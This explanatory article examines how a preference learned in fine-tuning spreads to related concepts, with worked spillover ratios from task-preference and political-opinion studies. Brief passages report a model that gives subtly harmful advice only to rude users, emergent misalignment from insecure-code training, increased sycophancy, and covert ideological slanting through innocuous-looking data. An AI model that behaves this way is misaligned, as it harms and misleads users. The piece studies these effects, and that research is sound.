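# How a Learned Preference About One Concept Spreads to Related Concepts in Language Models

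## What does it mean for a learned preference to spread?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions usefully and with a certain character (post-training). Companies and researchers often fine-tune it further on a small dataset of their own, for example to give it a house style or a stance on some topic. Fine-tuning can also change behavior that the dataset doesn't cover. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, a model fine-tuned on stories whose characters enjoy working on spreadsheets also chose logic puzzles more often. The questions are which other preferences change when a trainer changes one, in which direction, and by how much.

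### Reading a preference off a model

A preference here is a model's measurable tendency to choose, praise or score one thing above another, whether or not the model has feelings. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, which tests 20 models, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) likewise treat preferences as dispositions to choose, so they can set aside whether a model is conscious.

The most direct reading is a forced choice. The prompt offers two options, the model has to name one, and the experimenter counts. The order of the options needs swapping or randomising, because some models favour a position whatever stands in it; Wang and colleagues found large biases of this kind in several models and had to estimate them and take them out. Where the answer is a single token, there is no need to count at all. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) works from the logits, the raw scores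 that a model computes for each candidate token before turning them into probabilities. If A and B are the only permitted answers, with logits z_A and z_B, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B))

and the gap between the two logits settles the matter. A gap of zero means indifference, a gap of 1 means that the model picks A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has almost none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds "equal" and "depends" as possible answers to a set of moral dilemmas and excludes those replies from the ranking. A model's choices may also differ from what it says it prefers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows from economics the distinction between stated preferences, the principles a model gives in reply to a general question, and revealed preferences, the pattern in its decisions in concrete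 cases. Wang and colleagues had each model carry out the task it chose, so that the choice had a consequence.

A rating scores one item at a time, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that developers train mostly on comparisons and treat ratings as secondary. One clear advantage of ratings for studying spread is that the scores of two items can both go up.

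Preferences also show in free text, when the model isn't asked to make a choice. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had a model answer open questions several times and a second model score the political lean of each answer. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, instead had a model list the values each answer expresses, such as honesty or curiosity. This kind of measurement is noisier. When three human annotators read samples of Arora and colleagues' labelled text, at least one saw the intended value in about 77% of cases. For empathy the figure was only 38%, probably because people expect empathy from every chatbot and stop noticing it.

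The remaining measure is a reward score, which comes from a separate model and is easier to understand after the training methods have been explained.

### How training changes a preference

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of each token in those answers given everything before it. The loss function is the same as in pretraining (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but the data differ and the loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens. The dataset can be very small; Graham and colleagues used between 50 and 200 examples. Nothing in the procedure refers to preferences. If the answers praise tea, the model becomes more likely to praise tea, but no term in the loss refers to coffee.

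A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. Its training data are pairs of answers in which an annotator, human or machine, has chosen one and rejected the other. The usual recipe follows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for forced choices, and training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a high score for an answer about tea is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. Each score also has to combine many qualities, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's taste, which Lambert counts among the weak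 points of the approach. A comparison meant to teach honesty therefore also trains the model on every other difference between the two answers.

Preference training uses such comparisons to change the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers start from a model that can follow instructions, train a reward model on comparisons, and then let the language model write answers, raising the probability of those that score well. A penalty holds it near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the original, its loss on a pair is

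−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

which falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, each relative to where it began. Arora and colleagues used DPO to instil single values. They collected pairs in which exactly one answer expressed, say, honesty, and swapped the labels where necessary so that the honest answer always counted as chosen. DPO has a quirk that matters for spread. The margin between the two answers can widen while both become less probable, and Lambert reports a suspicion among researchers that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data altogether.

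Any of these methods can update every weight in the model, but many experimenters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because it is cheaper. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a correction from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r sets how thin LoRA's two matrices are, and α scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded its capacity. Those experiments measured how well a model learns what it is trained on, so two methods with equal results could still differ in how they change the rest of the model's behavior.

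Model editing aims to change something smaller, usually one fact. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a leading approach, "locate-then-edit". The editor first finds the layer where changing the internal activity at one decisive token most affects the answer. The editor then makes a calculated change to the weights, which should disturb other stored knowledge as little as possible. *EvoEdit* (2025) traces the approach to ROME, a 2022 method that MEMIT later extended to many edits at once. Researchers have since applied editing to biases as well as facts.

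### Tea, herbal tea, coffee and bicycles

The following terms help compare results across these methods. The target is the concept, topic or value that the training or edit was meant to change. A neighbour is a related concept that was absent from the training data. A shift is the preference score after the intervention minus either the score before it or the score of a comparison model. The comparison model is often the safer baseline because training on almost anything changes some answers. Spillover is a change, intended or not, in the model's preferences about anything other than the target. A negative control is a question whose answer should not change if preferences spread according to meaning. For example, Graham and colleagues, whose training data concerned economics, asked whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Spillover happens between concepts within one model, whereas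 *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning as the passing of a preference from one model to another through unrelated data such as lists of numbers.

The word "related" is imprecise. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to favour tea, and asks it before and after about herbal tea, coffee and bicycles, none of which came up in training. Whether and how its answers should change depends on which relation the preference spreads along.

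A learned preference might spread to other concepts according to how similar they are in meaning. Herbal tea appears in much the same sentences as tea, such as those about cups and steeping times, while coffee appears in some of them and bicycles in almost none. A preference for tea should then spread most to herbal tea, less to coffee, and least to bicycles.

When a preference spreads through a shared category, it affects everything in the category about equally and stops at the category's boundary. If the model generalizes the preference to hot drinks, coffee gains about as much as herbal tea. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) reports this pattern with meaningless labels. A model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris may also answer "crab" for Munich, since both cities are in Europe. How well this worked varied considerably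 between relations, and a label is not a preference, so the finding shows only that spread along category lines can happen.

Tea and coffee are also rivals, so training a model to prefer tea should make it like coffee less. A forced choice between the two can't test this, because any gain for tea is automatically a loss for coffee. Testing for real opposition requires asking about coffee alone or comparing it with some third thing. The model's liking for coffee may not fall, since Arora and colleagues found that training a model towards one value sometimes brought out contrasting values as well.

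Logical consequence is stricter. Liking tea doesn't by itself imply a view on coffee, but a reason for liking tea does. If the training texts praise tea for its caffeine, a consistent model should also favour coffee, but that reason doesn't extend to most herbal teas, which have no caffeine.

Finally, the same kind of people may like both things. For example, the typical tea lover in the pretraining text might also cycle to work, keep camomile in the cupboard and avoid coffee. Training on tea could then bring out the whole character, including the cycling. Graham and colleagues found a real case when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers about music in the voice of a conservative country music fan, and its answers on politics moved to the right. It presumably helped that their music data conveyed a person as well as a taste.

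| If the spread follows | Herbal tea | Coffee | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar meaning | large rise | smaller rise | no change |
| shared category (hot drinks) | rise | similar rise | no change |
| opposition (tea against coffee) | no change | fall | no change |
| logical consequence (tea praised for caffeine) | no change | rise | no change |
| the same kind of people (as imagined above) | rise | fall | rise |

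A rise in herbal tea alone is weak evidence for any one relation, since three of the five predict it. Coffee is better for telling them apart. Bicycles are a sound negative control for every row except the last, where they are the most informative of the three items, so whether a question is a control depends on the explanation being tested. Real pairs are harder to interpret than invented ones because the relations overlap. For example, spreadsheets and logic puzzles both count as analytical work and plausibly appeal to the same people, so the spreadsheet result alone is not enough to choose between those two explanations.

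### When spread is the aim

Much of training would be pointless without spread. A developer who teaches honesty uses a limited number of examples, such as a model admitting to an error in some code or to not knowing a date, but wants the model to be honest in every other conversation too. In the terms above, those other conversations are part of the target. If the developer had only wanted the model to admit coding errors, new candour about dates would be spillover, even though the weights and behaviour might be exactly the same. Whether a case is target or neighbour depends on what the trainer intended, and the data is the optimiser's only source of information about that intention.

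People who work on model editing explicitly ask that an edit take effect, carry over to rephrasings and to new problems that depend on it (generalization), and leave unrelated knowledge alone (locality). Too little spread is therefore also a failure, because a model that gives the new answer to one wording of a question and the old answer to another has not learned what the editor wanted. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes progress on generalization as still far from satisfactory.

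A preference can also spread too far. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on defensible answers about economics gave it new opinions on criminal justice, which a firm doing the fine-tuning would not expect. They point out that someone could do this on purpose with data that passes moderation. Side effects can also be mixed. Arora and colleagues found that training towards positive values made models safer, but that training towards any of the values they studied made models more validating and sycophantic.

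A learned behaviour can spread to new topics while remaining limited to the trigger it was trained with. In one experiment from *Story Imprinting*, 100 of 6,000 training stories showed a helpful character who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, on subjects the stories had not covered, and in none with a polite user. Learned preferences can also spread beyond the conditions they were trained under. OpenAI rewarded a fondness for goblins under a single "Nerdy" personality, but it also appeared outside that personality, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

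Both kinds of failure arise because the training data does not provide enough evidence to identify the right model. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* describes this as an identifiability problem, because many different models fit the edit data equally well but differ on everything else. In the tea drinker example, a dataset that praises tea fits a model that favours all hot drinks as well as it fits one that favours only tea. The training method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, determines which model results, and researchers do not yet understand that bias well.

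## How can the spread be measured, and what does a clear case look like?

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a dataset how far a preference will spread, so they have to train a model and measure what changed. The spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting*, from September 2026, is one of the clearest cases. The experimenters closely controlled what the training data conveyed and tested the model on several kinds of tasks that were not in the data.

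### A liking that nobody states

The experimenters had one language model write conversations between a person seeking help and a person giving it. Each conversation was about either a spreadsheet task, such as cataloguing 312 paperbacks, or emotional support, such as comforting someone whose dog had just died. The helper always gave competent advice and never mentioned enjoying or disliking the work.

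A second language model then turned the conversations into short stories by adding narration around the unchanged dialogue. In the narration, a helper who likes the task might pull the materials closer or talk faster, while one who dislikes it might tense for a moment or keep the materials at a distance. The neutral version describes only people moving about and the furniture in the room. Two more models read the narration, and the experimenters discarded any story in which either model found an outright statement of preference, such as a mention of the helper's reluctance.

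This produced three datasets of 4,000 stories each. In the "like" dataset, the helpers enjoy spreadsheets and dislike emotional support. In the "dislike" dataset, these preferences are reversed, and in the neutral dataset, the helpers show no attitude to either. The experimenters used LoRA to fine-tune Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 on each dataset separately, with one pass through the data. They repeated every run with four random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

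The model only wrote stories on request during training, and was then tested on which of two tasks it would prefer to do, answering A or B. The experimenters paired 20 spreadsheet tasks with 20 emotional support tasks in every combination and in both orders, for a total of 800 prompts, and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. Copying phrases from the stories can't explain a change on this test, because no character in them states a preference between tasks.

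The untrained model chose the spreadsheet task with a probability of 36%, the model trained on neutral stories with 43%, the like model with 66% and the dislike model with 16%. So the preference transferred from the characters to the model. To test whether it also spread, the experimenters had the models choose between logic tasks, such as a hard Sudoku, and "comfort media", such as a romance novel to suit someone's mood. The stories covered neither. The untrained model chose logic 38% of the time, the neutral model 36%, the like model 61% and the dislike model 32%.

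### How much of the preference reached other tasks

A simple way to compare neighbours is the spillover ratio, which is the neighbour's shift divided by the target's shift. A ratio of 0 means that the neighbour did not move, and a ratio of 1 means that it moved as much as the target. With two oppositely trained models, the shift is the gap between them:

spillover ratio = (neighbour, like − neighbour, dislike) / (target, like − target, dislike)

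For logic tasks this gives (61 − 32) / (66 − 16) = 29 / 50 = 0.58. *Story Imprinting* doesn't report ratios, but its percentages are enough to calculate them, including those for two more neighbours and for a second experiment in which the stories were about Latin and botany.

| Choice (the percentages are for the first option) | Like model | Dislike model | Gap in points | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
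| **Spreadsheets** or emotional support (target) | 66% | 16% | 50 | |
| Logic or comfort media | 61% | 32% | 29 | 0.58 |
| Tabletop strategy or heartfelt writing | 41% | 24% | 17 | 0.34 |
| Investing or celebrations and gifts | 50% | 37% | 13 | 0.26 |
| **Latin** or botany (target) | 81% | 22% | 59 | |
| Ancient Greek or zoology | 84% | 28% | 56 | 0.95 |
| Cryptography or fungi | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.34 |
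| Linguistics or geology | 77% | 62% | 15 | 0.25 |

All six neighbours moved in the same direction as their target. Ancient Greek moved almost as much as Latin, while linguistics and cryptography moved a quarter to a third as much. This looks like spread by similarity of meaning, though the order is sometimes unexpected. For example, investing moved the least relative to its target of the three neighbours in its group, even though people do much of their investing work in spreadsheets.

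Percentages can distort such comparisons, because a model that already chooses something 90% of the time has little room to move. Converting them to log-odds, the scale on which the gap between two logits is measured, removes most of that problem. The ratios for the spreadsheet experiment are then about 0.52, 0.34 and 0.23, so the pattern doesn't depend on the scale. The ratios would still be unreliable if training had moved the target by only three points, because dividing by such a small shift magnifies ordinary noise.

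The gap between the like and dislike models also hides a difference between them, which appears when each is compared with a common baseline.

| Model | Baseline | Shift on spreadsheets | Shift on logic | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | neutral model | +23 | +25 | 1.09 |
| Dislike | neutral model | −27 | −4 | 0.15 |
| Like | untrained model | +30 | +23 | 0.77 |
| Dislike | untrained model | −20 | −6 | 0.30 |

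Relative to the neutral model, the liking for spreadsheets spread fully to logic, while the dislike of spreadsheets hardly spread at all. The overall ratio of 0.58 is an average of these two very different results. Using the untrained model as the baseline narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. The neutral model still chose logic 36% of the time, so that rate had room to fall, and a lack of room doesn't explain why the dislike spread so little.

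The design doesn't show that likes spread and dislikes don't, because each dataset contains both. The characters who dislike spreadsheets also like emotional support, and the forced choice at the end can reflect liking one option or disliking the other. Perhaps choosing a romance novel for someone is less closely related to comforting the bereaved than Sudoku is to spreadsheets. In that case, a preference for emotional support would barely affect the choice between logic and comfort media, even if likes and dislikes spread equally well. As with tea and coffee, separate ratings or comparisons with a third option would show whether likes spread more than dislikes.

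### What a convincing experiment needs

The spreadsheet experiment's greatest strength is that it trained models in opposite directions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows why this matters. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to express conservative opinions and the second liberal ones. The Southern model did support the right to bear arms more strongly than the original model, which alone would have looked like confirmation. But so did the coastal model, and on most questions the two resembled each other more than either resembled the original. Terry suggests that both may have learned to express opinions, which the original model tended to avoid, or may have become less coherent. A difference between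 oppositely trained models rules out such explanations, because effects shared by both trainings cancel out.

An experimenter needs a neutral fine-tune to measure how much the like and dislike training each contributed, because comparing the two opposite models shows only the gap between them. When the *Story Imprinting* experimenters repeated the spreadsheet training on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the untrained model chose spreadsheets 24% of the time, the like model 67% and the dislike model 19%. Neutral stories also moved GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets, for reasons the experimenters did not investigate, so the fall from 24% to 19% is not evidence that the dislike stories had an effect. Comparing the like and dislike models avoids this problem and gives a gap of 48 points, close to the 50 in Kimi-K2.6.

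But neutral data is hard to write. Graham and colleagues included a "balanced" version of their economics answers, and the model trained on it ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Either the balanced answers leaned right or the original model leaned left of balanced, and we can't tell which from this experiment. When the training data teaches a skill, the best comparison is often a model trained on the same skill without the feature suspected of causing the spread. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They compared each such model with a counterpart trained on secure code, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model's behavior slightly worse.

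Testing neighbours at several distances helps show which relation the preference follows, which logic tasks alone could not settle. The steep drop from Ancient Greek to linguistics is evidence against the preference spreading through a single category such as "the study of language", since that should have raised both about equally. This argument would be stronger if the experimenters had ranked the neighbours by distance before training, for example by asking people to rate how similar the tasks are. Once researchers have seen the results, they can too easily decide that whatever moved least was furthest away.

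*Story Imprinting* reports no negative control for its task preferences, which is its main gap. A control could have been a choice that should not shift, such as one between two kinds of holiday. If that choice had shifted too, part of the shift on logic tasks might reflect something more general than a taste for analysis. Graham and colleagues did include controls. Their models trained on economics changed on many political topics but barely changed on the control questions. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. A judge model then scored, from 0 to 1, how credulous or wellness-like its answers to other questions were. Scores rose by 0.49 on health questions, 0.21 on science questions and 0.27 on control questions. At least some of the rise on the control questions was probably due to a change of tone that affected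 everything the model wrote. Without the controls, the rise on science questions would have looked like a spread of pseudoscientific belief.

Repeating the training with several seeds guards against chance results, since outcomes can vary considerably between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference from its counterpart fine-tuned on secure code was about 1 point out of 10 and not statistically significant with one seed, and about 2 points and highly significant with the other. Even when an effect appears consistently, its size can vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tuned model became more harmful than its base model, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from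 0.73 to 0.82 across runs that differed only in their seed.

Varying the fine-tuning seed doesn't show how much the result depends on chance differences in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. The models finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. After identical fine-tuning on a new geometric task, their accuracy on combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, and for most of them the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed had. These models are tiny and were trained only on geography, so the relative effects of the two seeds may not be the same in a commercial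 chatbot. Still, four seeds on one base model measure only how reliably that model spreads a preference, and other base models may differ. The replication on GPT-4.1 is therefore more informative than another four seeds on Kimi-K2.6 would have been.

The last precaution concerns scoring, because a language model that grades free-text answers may be biased or react to tone. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same 100 answers to two different judge models, the judges agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of the judges gave the same score 94% of the time when it regraded the answers, which shows that a judge can be very consistent without being right. *Story Imprinting* used judges to filter its stories but not to measure the preference. Graham and colleagues checked their judged results with A/B questions, which a program scored by matching letters,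 and found the same pattern across topics.

Letter answers have weaknesses too. A model that always picks A will score exactly 50% when each pair is shown in both orders, the same as an indifferent model, so experimenters should also report how often the answer changes with the order. The Kimi models also never had to carry out the task they chose, unlike the models that Wang and colleagues tested. The experiment therefore shows that training on stories changed the models' answers about which tasks they would prefer, but not whether they would also pick those tasks, or work harder at them, when given the chance.

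### Did the model learn the value or the surface feature?

Even an experiment that meets all these conditions can leave it unclear which concept the learned preference is about. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain a treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that watches these choices could learn that the patient values being informed or that the patient likes family doctors, since every choice so far fits both. The two lessons lead to different predictions only when the patient has to choose between a surgeon who explains treatments and a family doctor who doesn't.

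Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, turned this idea into a test. They first link a value to a surface feature and then break the link. A model sees a series of choices by one user, who might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal assistant that promotes justice. It then has to predict the user's choice between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. If v₁ and s₁ are the value and the surface feature that the user has favoured, and v₂ and s₂ the alternatives, the examples all have the form

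(v₁, s₁) preferred to (v₂, s₂)

and the test question offers (v₁, s₂) against (v₂, s₁). The share of predictions that follow the value is the deep value generalization rate. It is 1 for a model that always follows the value, 0 for one that always follows the surface feature, and 0.5 for one that guesses.

The benchmark covers 11 values, drawn from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and 20 surface features that human raters considered shallow. Ashkinaze and colleagues put 12,000 questions to each of nine models. The average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples did not raise the rate, which was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered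 it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features.

The examples support both readings equally, so the rate measures which one a model tends towards. A low rate isn't exactly a mistake, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the choice in line with the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Part of the difficulty seems to be working out the value, since the models did well when they were told which values the options expressed. Human participants predicted the choice correctly 91% of the time, but they already knew the user's value and didn't have to infer it, so their score doesn't show how people would do on the full test.

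The benchmark's "training phase" consists of 5, 20 or 40 examples in the prompt, and the models' weights don't change. This limits the result considerably, because the rate measures how an already trained model interprets somebody else's choices, while the spreadsheet experiment changed what the model itself chose. Graham and colleagues found that a few training examples in a prompt moved GPT-4.1 much less on unrelated topics than fine-tuning on the full dataset did, so prompting can't substitute for training here. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work. The nine models are also old by now, the newest dating from April 2025.

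A similar experiment does involve training, though it concerns correct answers rather than values. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a small tag, "(Reward: 5)", always appeared beside the right option. The models could learn to answer the questions or to follow the tag. When Jia and Wu moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" worked just as well. Yet without any tag, the models still answered 72 to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so they had learned to do both. An ordinary test, without tags, would have shown only that they could answer the questions.

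This happened only when the link between tag and answer was strong. On another set of questions, a model followed the misplaced tag 95% of the time if the tag had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right half the time. Preference training also produced this dependence. After DPO with tags that were always right, the model scored the wrongly tagged letter highest on 62% or 81% of questions, depending on how strongly the training kept the model close to its starting point. A printed tag is much easier to spot than a formal tone, so these figures probably overstate what would happen with values and styles. They do show that fine-tuning, like prompting, can attach a behavior to a surface feature that merely accompanied the intended one.

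Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve this. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theoretical result that, for a simplified class of models, DPO keeps relying on such accidental features even with unlimited examples from the same source. The spreadsheet stories contain a similar link between spreadsheets and analytical work. The like model may have come to favour analytical thinking, or tables and things that resemble them, and Sudoku involves both. A choice between arranging the guest list for a memorial service in a spreadsheet and solving a riddle in conversation would help to tell the two preferences apart.

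## Does changing a model's opinion on one topic change its opinions on others?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns politics, where people's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. An American who wants lower taxes is also more likely than average to oppose gun control, although neither view implies the other. Language models learn from text in which such views occur together, so training a model on one of them might make it more likely to express the others.

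### Six topics, from the left and from the right

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* To build their dataset, IdeoINST, they took survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4 write about 1,000 more on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then answered every question twice, once from the left and once from the right, without naming its leaning. Before training, they removed any question that a language model judged relevant to a topic other than its own. They then fine-tuned Meta's small open model Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on answers with a single leaning about a single topic, and asked the fine-tuned models about all six.

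GPT-4 also labelled the fine-tuned models' answers as left, neutral or right, which gives a bias score between −1 and 1:

S = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

GPT-3.5 originally scored −0.82 on race and −0.52 on science. After training on right-leaning answers about race, it scored 0.69 on race and about 0.35 on science.

Chen and colleagues publish the share of each label, which lets readers calculate spillover ratios from the oppositely trained models. For Llama-2, the average gap between the right-trained and left-trained copies was 1.57 on the topic they were trained on and 0.96 on the other five, a ratio of 0.61. For GPT-3.5, the gaps were 1.67 and about 1.5, a ratio of about 0.9, so its opinions on the other topics moved almost as far as its opinions on the trained topic.

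The ratio varies a lot between single topics. In Llama-2, it was 0.32 after training on immigration and 1.07 after training on science. The science ratio is high mostly because its denominator is small, since questions about science rarely produce partisan answers. GPT-4 labelled 64% of the dataset's supposedly right-leaning science answers as neutral. The overall average is more reliable because each topic counts equally as target and as neighbour.

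Left-leaning training moved Llama-2 to the left on every other topic, but right-leaning training moved it to the right less reliably. Training on right-leaning answers about immigration shifted its score on guns further left, from −0.06 to −0.25, and training on right-leaning answers about guns had almost no effect on its immigration or science scores. The same asymmetry appeared in a smaller experiment, where training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender lowered Llama-2's immigration score from about zero to −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers hardly changed it.

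Part of the spread may come from the prompt Chen and colleagues used, which told the model to give an answer reflecting a distinct political ideology. They therefore measured which side a model takes when told to take one, and that may change more easily than the opinions it volunteers. GPT-4 also both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so a model that had only picked up GPT-4's stock partisan phrases could have appeared to change its opinions. To check this, Chen and colleagues used the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public quiz written by people, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet label the answers. All 12 fine-tuned versions of each model had moved in the direction of their training. Llama-2's rightward shifts were again weaker, at 0.03 to 0.34, compared with 0.52 to 0.71 for its leftward shifts.

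### Two hundred answers about economics

The IdeoINST answers are openly political, so Graham and colleagues tested whether drier, textbook-style material would have the same effect. They wrote 200 questions about economics, with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On what a government should tax, for example, the right-leaning answer favours consumption, on the grounds that capital is mobile and taxing it discourages investment. The left-leaning answer favours including capital and wealth, because they are concentrated at the top. Graham and colleagues used keyword filters and manual review to exclude other subjects, then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

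To measure the effect, they had a judge model place every reply on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p in category k, the shift is

Δ_k(p) = s̄_k(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄_k(p, original model)

where s̄ is the mean score over repeated replies. A negative shift is therefore a move to the right. Averaging over a category's prompts gives the shift for the category, and the "breadth" of the spread is the range of categories whose shift differs significantly from zero. All ten ideological categories qualified for both the right-trained and the left-trained model, including these six:

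| Category | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions (target) | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

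Graham and colleagues report a mean shift outside economics of −0.19 for the right-trained model and +0.17 for the left-trained one. The models differ by 0.36 on these questions and by 0.49 on new economics questions, so the spillover ratio is about 0.73. This is between the ratios for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, but the comparison is rough because the scale and questions differ.

Which topics moved most looks better explained by spread through a shared category, such as "left-wing positions", or through the kind of person who holds them, than by similarity of meaning. Environmental policy is much closer to economics than medicine or the history of earlier centuries is, yet the left-trained model moved less on the environment than on either of those topics.

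The models' answers also shifted in eight categories of everyday preference, such as food and holidays, though the shifts were largest on ideological topics. Answers to the 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely changed. Graham and colleagues also asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose right over left 44.5% of the time, the right-trained model 49% and the left-trained model 36%. Choices between east and west did not change. Turning right at a fork has no connection to political positions such as support for low taxes, so a little of the spread seems to come from the words "left" and "right" themselves.

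Two checks did not use a judge model. The first had 159 questions, each with a left-coded and a right-coded option. The left-trained model picked the left-coded option 84% of the time, and the right-trained model picked it 23% of the time. The second used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. Graham and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. The original model matched Democrats slightly better than Republicans, by 0.047 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Right-leaning training reduced that difference to 0.008, and left-leaning training increased it to 0.072.

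The spread also appears patchier on OpinionsQA than in the judged scores. The gap between the oppositely trained models was 0.24 in a survey on gun policy and 0.14 in one on economic inequality, but close to zero in those on race, automation and trust in science. The measure can only detect a shift where the two parties answer differently, which may explain the result for automation. That explanation is less convincing for race, because American opinion on race divides sharply by party.

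### Finance, human resources and country music

Because a company is unlikely to fine-tune a chatbot on 200 slanted essays about tax policy, Graham and colleagues tried datasets closer to commercial use. One had 62 questions about topics such as portfolio allocation, revenue forecasting and pricing, again in a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. The left-leaning version moved GPT-4.1's other opinions by +0.13 and the right-leaning version by −0.14, which were 78% and 73% of the effects of the corresponding economics essays. Another dataset had 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant who explains individual problems in terms of structures and systems. It moved the model's other opinions by +0.15, or 90% of the effect of the left-leaning essays.

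The human resources result is less surprising than it looks, because its questions cover pronouns, pay equity and why women leave a firm. These are already political topics, so some of the other topics were closely related to them. The result also has no right-leaning counterpart for comparison. However, general side effects of fine-tuning are an unlikely explanation, because the balanced economics data moved the same model in the opposite direction.

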